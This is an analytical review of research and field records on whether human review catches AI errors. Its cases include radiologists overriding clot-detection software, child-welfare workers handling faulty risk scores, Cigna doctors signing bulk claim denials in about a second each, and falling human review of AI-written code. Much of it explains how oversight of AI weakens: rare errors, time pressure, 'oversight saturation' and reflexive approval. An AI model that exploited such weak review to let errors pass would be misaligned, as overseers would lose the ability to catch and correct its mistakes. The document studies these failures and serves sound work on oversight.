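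In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors use a description of a patient to work out what is wrong. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 averaged 76%, and those who couldn't averaged 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These doctors could consult the model or ignore it, so the trial did not test review in which a person must approve an AI's answer. It does show that giving people a more accurate system doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. GPT-4 alone scored higher on these written cases than doctors with access to it. That doesn't justify using its answers directly with real patients, because written cases leave out much of what a doctor has to find out.

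Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy, meaning how such systems work and go wrong. Training is a popular safeguard and the AI Act requires it for reviewers, so the trial would be worth repeating with more doctors and with other professions. A single author chose the studies for this review and did not aim to include every one, so other relevant trials may exist.

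Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that the main difficulty in checking a language model's answers is that reviewers usually know the system is right most of the time. They recreated this situation with members of the public in two studies using GPT-4.

In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. Participants gave their own view, discussed the question with the model and then answered again. Half of the participants first had to read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. Reading these arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no advantage overall.

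This can happen because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so even a small rise in reviewers' mistakes on its correct answers could cancel out the gain from catching more errors. A company should therefore not adopt a checking procedure just because it helps reviewers find errors.

In the second study, people could search the internet to check GPT-4's longer answers, and some also had a research guide written by the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A company that requires reviewers to check sources before they click "approve" may therefore also make them more confident in the errors they miss.

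An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, since people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right.

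If this explanation is correct, the reviewers contributed knowledge the model lacked, but little skill in judging its arguments. Their contribution would shrink as models learn more. A loan officer who knows the local housing market could still add information a newer model lacks, while one with only general knowledge of finance might not.

### When people and AI do better together

Individual experiments differ in many ways, so it helps to look at many of them together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are relevant to human review.

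On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). But they did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which means the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it.

A company that sells an AI assistant can truthfully say people do better with it, but that doesn't show that human review makes the AI more accurate.

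The most useful result concerns who was better to begin with. When people alone had outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI had been better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The following examples show the pattern. The first two come from a study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the medical one from Sánchez's review, and the last two from the Joint Research Centre's experiment with its generic AI:

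| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% score | 92% score | 76% score |
| Lending 100 points | 109.1 repaid | 119.8 repaid | 109.8 repaid |
| Hiring someone to do sums | 59.1 solved | 64.8 solved | 59.9 solved |

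People and AI together did better than either alone only on the bird pictures. The AI alone got 27% of the pictures wrong and together they got 10% wrong, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, the error rate rose from 27% to 31% because people introduced more errors than they corrected. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, so the different outcomes probably had something to do with how good people were at each task.

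Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The lending and hiring figures may overstate how well the AI performed, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on whom to test their finished models.

Companies often buy an AI system because it is more accurate than their staff. If the pattern holds outside experiments, this is the situation in which a human reviewer is most likely to lower the system's accuracy. Review may still be worthwhile in case the system breaks down.

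The heart-sound experiment raises a doubt about that insurance. In its last three blocks, people alone were better than the AI, so the meta-analysis suggests that combining them should have helped. Instead, participants did worse with the AI than without it. One difference may be that the AI started out well and deteriorated without warning, while participants still believed it was 96% accurate. People may be able to improve on an AI they know is weak but still fail when one they trust gets worse.

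The type of task also made a difference. In decisions between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. This gain was not statistically significant, because only 34 of the results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was. This doesn't show that people review texts better than decisions, because creating a document with an AI's help involves much more than finding the mistakes in one.

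On average, showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant. But some combinations worked very well and others very badly, and 97.7% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance.

The meta-analysis is also dated, since its search ended in June 2023 and it includes no experiments with current language models. The results had already changed over time, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction. Researchers may have become better at designing ways for people and AI to work together, or they may have chosen different tasks.

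### How far experiments resemble real work

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a reviewer would see at work. Over the four blocks of heart sounds, half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms showed cancer, because an experiment with a realistic share of cancers would need thousands of images to include enough of them. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found five or six cancers per 1,000 women.

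This makes the total damage look greater than it would be in practice. If reviewers miss 42% of errors, 210 errors per 1,000 decisions remain uncorrected when half of the outputs are wrong, but only about four remain when 1% are wrong.

But reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment got wrong recommendations in half their cases on average, all within one session, and most still didn't notice the decline. A loan officer whose system is wrong once in 100 cases might go for days without seeing a mistake. The experiment can't show the officer's detection rate, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be higher than the doctors'.

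Overriding correct advice also does more damage when the AI is usually right, and the doctors departed from at least one in ten correct recommendations in the first block. Loan officers who are used to a good system would probably override it much less often, but experiments in which people see only wrong advice can't confirm this.

Experiments may also underestimate reviewers by giving them too little information. The bankers and recruiters saw the same six characteristics as the generic AI, and without its help they chose no better than chance. Several told the interviewers they wanted more information, such as a résumé or the reasons behind a loan application. In practice, a loan officer can phone the applicant about a missed payment, and a doctor can examine the patient or ask a colleague.

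People may not always use these opportunities. Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness, time pressure and competing tasks to make review harder in hospitals than it was in their experiment. In the mammography study reported by AuntMinnie, readers took 25 seconds for an image set without AI marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. Checking extra marks therefore takes time that a busy department may not have.

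A workplace can also catch failures that an individual reviewer misses. If a bank's scoring system suddenly rejected twice as many applicants, someone looking at the monthly totals might notice before any loan officer did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and providers can detect such changes more easily than individual doctors because they can compare results across many patients. Participants in the experiment had no such figures and no colleagues who might have warned them.

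## What does human review achieve in everyday work?

Human review varies widely in everyday work. Some radiologists have corrected hundreds of an AI system's mistakes, while some insurance doctors have signed denials without opening the patient's file. Records of real work avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but they rarely include the correct answers, and organisations seldom do the same work without review for comparison.

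Of the main examples below, a study of a US child-welfare hotline has the most useful comparison, because a software fault gave some cases the wrong score and others the right one. A study of a software company compares developers before and after they started using AI, but has no comparison group for review itself. The best-known study of radiologists' overrides also has no comparison group, and the records of the insurer Cigna are a single case.

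### Radiologists who overrode an AI system

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* mentions a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right in nearly nine in ten of those cases. The figures match those from a study at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. Its radiologists used software from Aidoc to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. They interpreted the scans themselves and also had the software's result, with a heat map showing the locations of possible clots.

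*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that radiologists and AI software agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. Chest specialists then reviewed every disagreement and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of cases and with the software in 11.3%.

This figure measures how often the radiologists' overrides were correct. It isn't the detection rate, because it leaves out scans on which the radiologist and the software made the same mistake. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) reports 708 disagreements, so the radiologists caught about 628 of the software's errors. The reported figures don't show how many errors remain among the other 31,793 scans. If both were wrong on 0.1% of those scans, the radiologists missed about 32 errors and their detection rate was 95%. If both were wrong on 1%, the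 radiologists missed about 318 errors and the rate was 66%.

The same gap affects a figure from Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, one of the researchers, who says radiologists who had the AI's result found 99.2% of the clots. If nobody rechecked the scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed, a scan with a clot that both missed would count as healthy, and the true percentage would be lower.

The results do allow a comparison between the software alone and the software with a radiologist, since any shared errors are the same in both. The radiologists corrected about 628 errors and added about 80, a false override rate of about 0.25%. Their review therefore removed a net total of about 548 errors, or 17 per 1,000 scans. By the reported percentages, roughly 25 of the 80 added errors were clots that the software had found and the radiologist rejected. In the others, the radiologist reported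 a clot that the specialists didn't confirm, which could lead to unnecessary treatment with blood thinners.

In an earlier analysis of the same scans, presented in December 2024, the radiologists were right in 545 of the 708 disagreements (77%) and the software was right in 163. By those figures, review still removed 382 more errors than it added. The difference between this 77% and the later 89% shows that deciding who was right in such a study also takes judgment.

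It would be harder to show that the software helped the radiologists. That would take a comparison with radiologists working without AI, since a hospital is unlikely to let software diagnose clots by itself. The Northwell study had no such group, but a study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham included a comparison period. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* reports that using AI to sort the queue of scans shortened patients' waiting times but didn't make radiologists more accurate or reduce the share of clots they missed. The researchers wanted larger samples to better assess missed clots.

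Radiologists aren't always more accurate than AI. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared the original radiology reports of 3,316 patients with the output of an AI system. Radiologists missed 60 of 717 clots and raised nine false alarms, while the AI missed 23 and raised two. The radiologists and the AI disagreed about 95 patients, and the error counts imply that the AI was right about roughly 70 of them.

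Here the human was right in only about a quarter of the disagreements, compared with almost nine in ten at Northwell. One likely reason is that Northwell's radiologists knew the software's result before they finished their reports. If the software flagged a clot they had missed, they could accept the finding, and the case never became a disagreement. In the retrospective study, the AI processed the scans afterwards, so the radiologists presumably could not correct their reports. A high success rate for overrides may therefore partly reflect how often reviewers accept good advice.

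People and software can also make different mistakes, which gives review more to work with. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* tested both on scans from three medical centres, outside routine work. The AI made 43 errors, mostly false alarms, and the radiologists made 29, mostly missed clots. Together they made seven. (The paper describes this as a 75.9% reduction compared with either one alone, but compared with the AI it is 84%.)

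The World Economic Forum article uses the Northwell result to argue that companies need experienced people, such as a bank manager who answers for a lending model's decisions. The result doesn't directly apply to lending, though the advice may be good. The radiologists examined the same images as the software and were trained to diagnose a clot without it. A loan officer has to predict whether someone will repay, perhaps from a red or green field on a screen. A bank could still copy the study's method by sending every disagreement to a second expert, as long as it also sends a random sample of the agreements.

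### When reviewers disagree less over time

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a larger study, shows how reviewers' behaviour can change after an AI system is introduced. It followed 389 radiologists who interpreted 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism at a large US academic health system, which introduced an AI tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022.

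If the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed a bright orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image. If it found nothing, the scan kept its place and got a grey marker. Either way, the radiologist could examine the full scan and reach a different conclusion.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. In the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stabilised. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the radiologists might have learned from experience that the tool was usually right, or might have become less careful.

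The override rate can't show how well radiologists review flags, because it doesn't show which flags were wrong. If 150 of every 1,000 flags were false alarms, for example, radiologists who rejected 300 flags must have rejected at least 150 real clots, while those who rejected 120 must have accepted at least 30 false alarms. The second group's decisions would probably be better for patients, since an untreated clot can kill. But if 250 of the flags were false alarms, that group would have accepted at least 130 of them.

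Patients' death rates within 30 days, 90 days and a year were roughly unchanged after the tool arrived. This is reassuring because each radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. But death rates are a coarse measure of how well human review works. The radiologists and the AI agreed on most scans, so even if the radiologists' overrides became much worse, few patients would be affected and overall death rates might not change noticeably.

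Follow-up scans offer some evidence about individual decisions, but only 3.8% of patients returned for one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't flag, 54% of the later scans showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, and some clots may have dissolved, since doctors treat diagnosed clots with blood thinners.

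The averages also hide large differences between people. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them, even after years of use. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the alerts, as a rough measure of engagement:

| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement when the AI flagged a clot |
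|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists ignored the tool and the most engaged checked it critically. If so, two reviewers can have the same override rate for opposite reasons. If a bank calculates one override rate for all its loan officers, the average could look acceptable even though some officers never look at the score and others never question it.

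### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of their software's errors, even though the right answer was much less certain than on a scan. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used hundreds of items of official data to produce a score from 1 to 20, which estimated the risk of later events such as the authorities removing the child from home.

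The highest-risk cases got the label "mandatory screen-in", meaning the worker was supposed to order an investigation. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline, so agreeing with the tool took less effort than overriding it.

The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong data, because database queries had returned zeros for items that should have had other values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

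Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been about the same.

Workers also handled some very large errors well. They investigated cases that should have been marked for mandatory investigation about as often when the tool displayed a low score as when it displayed the correct one, even when the displayed risk of removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

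Workers did less well when the tool overestimated the risk. They investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label, so they could recognise wrong labels only to some extent. Below the highest range of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

A child with a low recalculated score can still be in danger, so the score can't establish whether a call worker made the right decision. The investigations provide a partial check. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a child-welfare case more than half the time when the displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the time for the rest. The call workers had therefore done more than match a statistical model they couldn't see. However, nobody investigated the cases they turned away, so the study can't show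 how many at-risk children they missed.

The workers don't seem to have avoided the tool's errors simply by ignoring it. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the cases it did label mandatory. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at around 45%, so they seem to have used the score to choose different cases.

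De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the details of the call and look up the original data, which were correct even where the tool had misread them. The workers also had experience making these decisions without a score. The researchers ask whether people who start the job after the tool was introduced would do as well.

The researchers also point out that the screen didn't show which data the tool had used. If it had, workers might have noticed the fault itself, as well as the cases that looked wrong. But they might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

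This evidence comes from a public agency, and the researchers couldn't vary its procedures to find out which ones mattered. A bank could expect similar results if its officers see the full application, have time to read it, and know how to judge it without the score. An officer who sees only the score can't notice that the system has recorded a salary as zero.

### Denying insurance claims in bulk

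At the insurer Cigna, doctors could sign a denial without looking at any information that might have shown it was wrong. Software called PxDx compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two matched an entry on Cigna's list, the claim went through automatically, according to a reporter interviewed by the US broadcaster PBS. Other claims went into batches of denials, which a company doctor then signed.

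Internal records obtained by the news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 denials took ten seconds.

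At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. That is enough to spend two minutes each on at most 3,000 claims, or 1%, even if the doctors studied only a few difficult claims and spent no time on the rest.

Cigna planned much more time for other decisions. Its dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, where a doctor asks the insurer to approve an expensive treatment in advance. The figure comes from a ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, an organisation of US doctors that campaigns for public health insurance. Medical directors complained that even that was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

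These records don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' insurance contracts. But a doctor who doesn't open a file can't catch a mistake that only the file would reveal, so the doctor's signature doesn't reduce the software's rate of such mistakes.

Cigna defended PxDx as a standard process similar to those of other insurers, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. It said it created the system to speed up approval of claims for certain routine screenings, and that a denial shouldn't cost patients more if they used a doctor in its network. These arguments don't show that the doctors' signatures prevented any errors.

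The litigation has resolved little so far. Patients sued in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had failed to examine claims individually as state law requires. Their complaint repeated the figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds, so it doesn't independently confirm them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton) reports that the judge later granted Cigna partial summary judgment, which decides part of a case without a trial. He left the patients a narrow opening to file a fourth amended complaint. The case was still open in August 2026, when both sides signed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

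PxDx seems to have worked from a fixed list, so it was probably simpler than the systems that companies now call AI, but that makes little difference to the human review. The case shows that a company can have a qualified professional sign every decision with almost no review, though one company's records can't show how common this is.

### Reviewing code written with AI

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of review. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before somebody merges it into the code. If the change causes trouble, a developer can revert (undo) it.

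*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one such company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

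Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The human reviews also became thinner. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get an approval without comment. Shares understate the change because the total was growing so fast. The table shows roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start, assuming that the 89% applied in early 2025:

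| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and commented on more of them. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The records also don't show whether reviewers who approved a change without comment had read the code and found nothing wrong, or had barely looked.

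The volume of work seems to have mattered more than whether AI wrote the code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. They also got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

#### What a flat revert rate can show

Despite these changes, the company's merge rate stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. A manager might conclude that the lost human reviews hadn't been catching many problems.

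The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Suppose developers revert 2% of the changes that a person has reviewed and 10% of the rest. When the share without human review rises from 11% to 32%, the overall revert rate should rise from about 2.9% to 4.6%, which the company would probably have noticed. But if developers revert only 3% of the changes without human review, the overall rate rises from about 2.1% to 2.3%, which would be easy to miss among everything else that changed.

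A revert also happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. A security hole may stay hidden for years. Code that works but is hard to understand may never be reverted, although it slows later work. If fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer problems, which would keep the revert rate low.

The growing number of pull requests also affects the revert rate. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and the number of reverts by 1.4. The share of pull requests that were reverted fell, but developers had 40% more failed changes to deal with.

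He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes that followed soon after a merge. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after one of their AI-written changes. But the researchers matched changes only by author and repository, the shared store that holds a program's code, so they couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the AI's code or something older.

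Even a perfect count of defects wouldn't isolate the effect of human review at this company. The AI reviewers might have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, or newer models might have made fewer mistakes. The researchers used difference-in-differences, the method used in the US study of workplace safety certificates, and found no increase in the share of reverts when a developer adopted AI. But the shift from human to automated review happened across the whole company, so they could describe it but not estimate its effect.

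The company could estimate how many serious defects its unreviewed changes contain by having experienced developers review a random sample of them. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so others may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on their reviewers.

#### Other software projects

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of many public software projects, found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. Among contributors who used AI, those who didn't own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. When people worked without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

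By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an AI agent had written it. The two findings may be compatible, because the median counts every project equally, regardless of size. If two small projects each review all ten of their pull requests and a large one skips review for 800 out of 1,000, the median project skips none, but 78% of all the pull requests go without review.

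Projects that skip reviews seem to do so selectively. They skipped review for 69% of the tests that agents wrote, 41% of their changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates varied only from 8% to 14%. Choosing what to review by risk is sensible if the projects judge the risk correctly, but a faulty test can hide a fault in the code it checks.

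Reviewers may also pay more attention to an agent's work in some projects. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four out of five agents attracted more comments on average than those written by people. The paper suggests that reviewers engage more actively with them, but the code could also have had more problems. Agents' pull requests still merged faster on average.

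The type of contributor may explain part of the difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific people produced much of the unreviewed AI work.

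Human review was least common among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", whose work was the most automated. By the end of the period, people reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. But people had reviewed only about 50% of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. Comparing the group only with other developers would therefore overstate AI's effect, because some of its members already tended to skip review.

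## Why does required review fail?

Requiring a loan officer to approve every AI decision doesn't ensure that the officer will notice a wrong one. The officer may see only the score, have less than a minute per case, or have stopped expecting errors because they are rare. Disagreeing with the AI may take more work than agreeing, and after a few years with the system the officer may have become worse at judging applications. These problems often occur together, but they don't all have the same remedy.

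### Rare errors

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and people miss a larger share of things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

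Doctors also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran what was in effect a seeded-error test at a US hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer still appeared in only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

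The two settings also differed in that radiologists in the session knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. The radiologists were looking for cancers rather than an AI system's mistakes, so the result applies to AI review only by analogy.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things didn't change significantly. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. The shift was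 larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, and loan officers rarely get that feedback.

Reviewers who become more reluctant to flag problems can still leave fewer errors in total. But this shift in response bias is dangerous when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

The radiologists may also have been less able to distinguish cancers from healthy mammograms in ordinary work than in the session. They raised false alarms on 20% of healthy mammograms in ordinary work and 27% in the session. The standard measure of this ability, d′, was about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the session, but with only 50 cancers, the difference could be due to chance.

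One possible reason is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, and to the researchers' surprise, mind wandering accounted for most of this effect in the majority of their analyses. The participants were members of the public working online, whose minds may wander more easily than a doctor's would when examining a patient's scan.

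In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in factories and aircraft, where engineers automate a process and leave a person to watch for faults. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm has to do it, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they have to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

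The half-hour limit may not apply to a loan officer, because opening one case after another is more active than watching a dial. But automation seems to make people less watchful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports an earlier experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Seeing an AI system fail may help people catch its later defects, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked an AI agent's work, which sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. When a task with a hidden defect came directly after an obvious failure, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and the numbers are small. Participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect.

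### Too little time

A partner at the consulting firm KPMG in India warns in Business Today that a team used to reviewing 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. A single reviewer handling 500 cases in an eight-hour day, without breaks, would have just under 58 seconds for each.

If a real check takes six minutes, a reviewer can check 80 of the day's 500 cases (16%) in eight hours. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in those cases and approves the other 420 unread. The reviewer then catches about 13% of all errors (16% × 80%). If the AI gets 5% of cases wrong, that is about three of the day's 25 errors.

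Even this estimate is generous, because it ignores the time needed to approve a case. If each approval takes ten seconds, the reviewer can check only 68 cases and the detection rate falls to 11%. Checking all 500 properly would take 50 hours, or more than six working days.

The calculation assumes that the 80 cases are no more likely than the others to contain errors. A reviewer who knew which cases were doubtful would do better, but there can still be more doubtful cases than one person can check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 500 cases a day, that would be 196 cases for the first system and 148 for the second. A company therefore can't work out how many reviewers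 it needs from a system's accuracy alone.

Better AI doesn't necessarily relieve the pressure either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents produce more than people can review. It describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex, possibly long before anything visibly goes wrong. The paper is an analytical framework and doesn't measure how often this happens.

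### Nothing to check the answer against

More time does little to help a reviewer who has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. For example, if a bank's system wrongly records an applicant's salary as zero, the summary it writes will also show no income. A refusal will look sensible to a loan officer who sees only that summary.

The formula for residual error shows how little such an officer can achieve. If officers can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, they override both equally often, so the detection rate *d* equals the false override rate. With an AI error rate of *e*, the share of decisions that are wrong after review becomes

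residual error = *e* + *d*(1 − 2*e*)

For yes-or-no decisions, officers who override the AI by guesswork increase the number of errors whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and the officers override 10% by guesswork, they correct 50 errors and spoil 950 correct decisions. That leaves 1,400 errors, compared with 500 if they had approved everything.

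A reviewer can spot some errors from the output alone, such as an applicant aged 200 or a summary that contradicts itself. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County also had the call and the original records.

A fuller account of the AI's work may not be enough to make review accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants saw a list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, and missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

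Bainbridge argued that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because it applies them faster than a person could and considers more factors. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should decide which results are acceptable. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" and argued that if people must check the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

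Review can also fail because some organisations send people only the cases that an AI system has flagged, so they never see the errors it can't recognise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Even when the simulated AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target if people reviewed just the flagged cases, compared with 27 if people also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases. These numbers depend on the study's assumptions, but better flagging of the types of error an AI system can detect would not reveal the others.

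### A click to accept, a written reason to reject

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK.

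Officials must write an explanation and tick boxes to reject a recommendation, but "no explanation is required" to accept one, according to the Guardian's account of the training documents, cited by EIN, a British immigration information service. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

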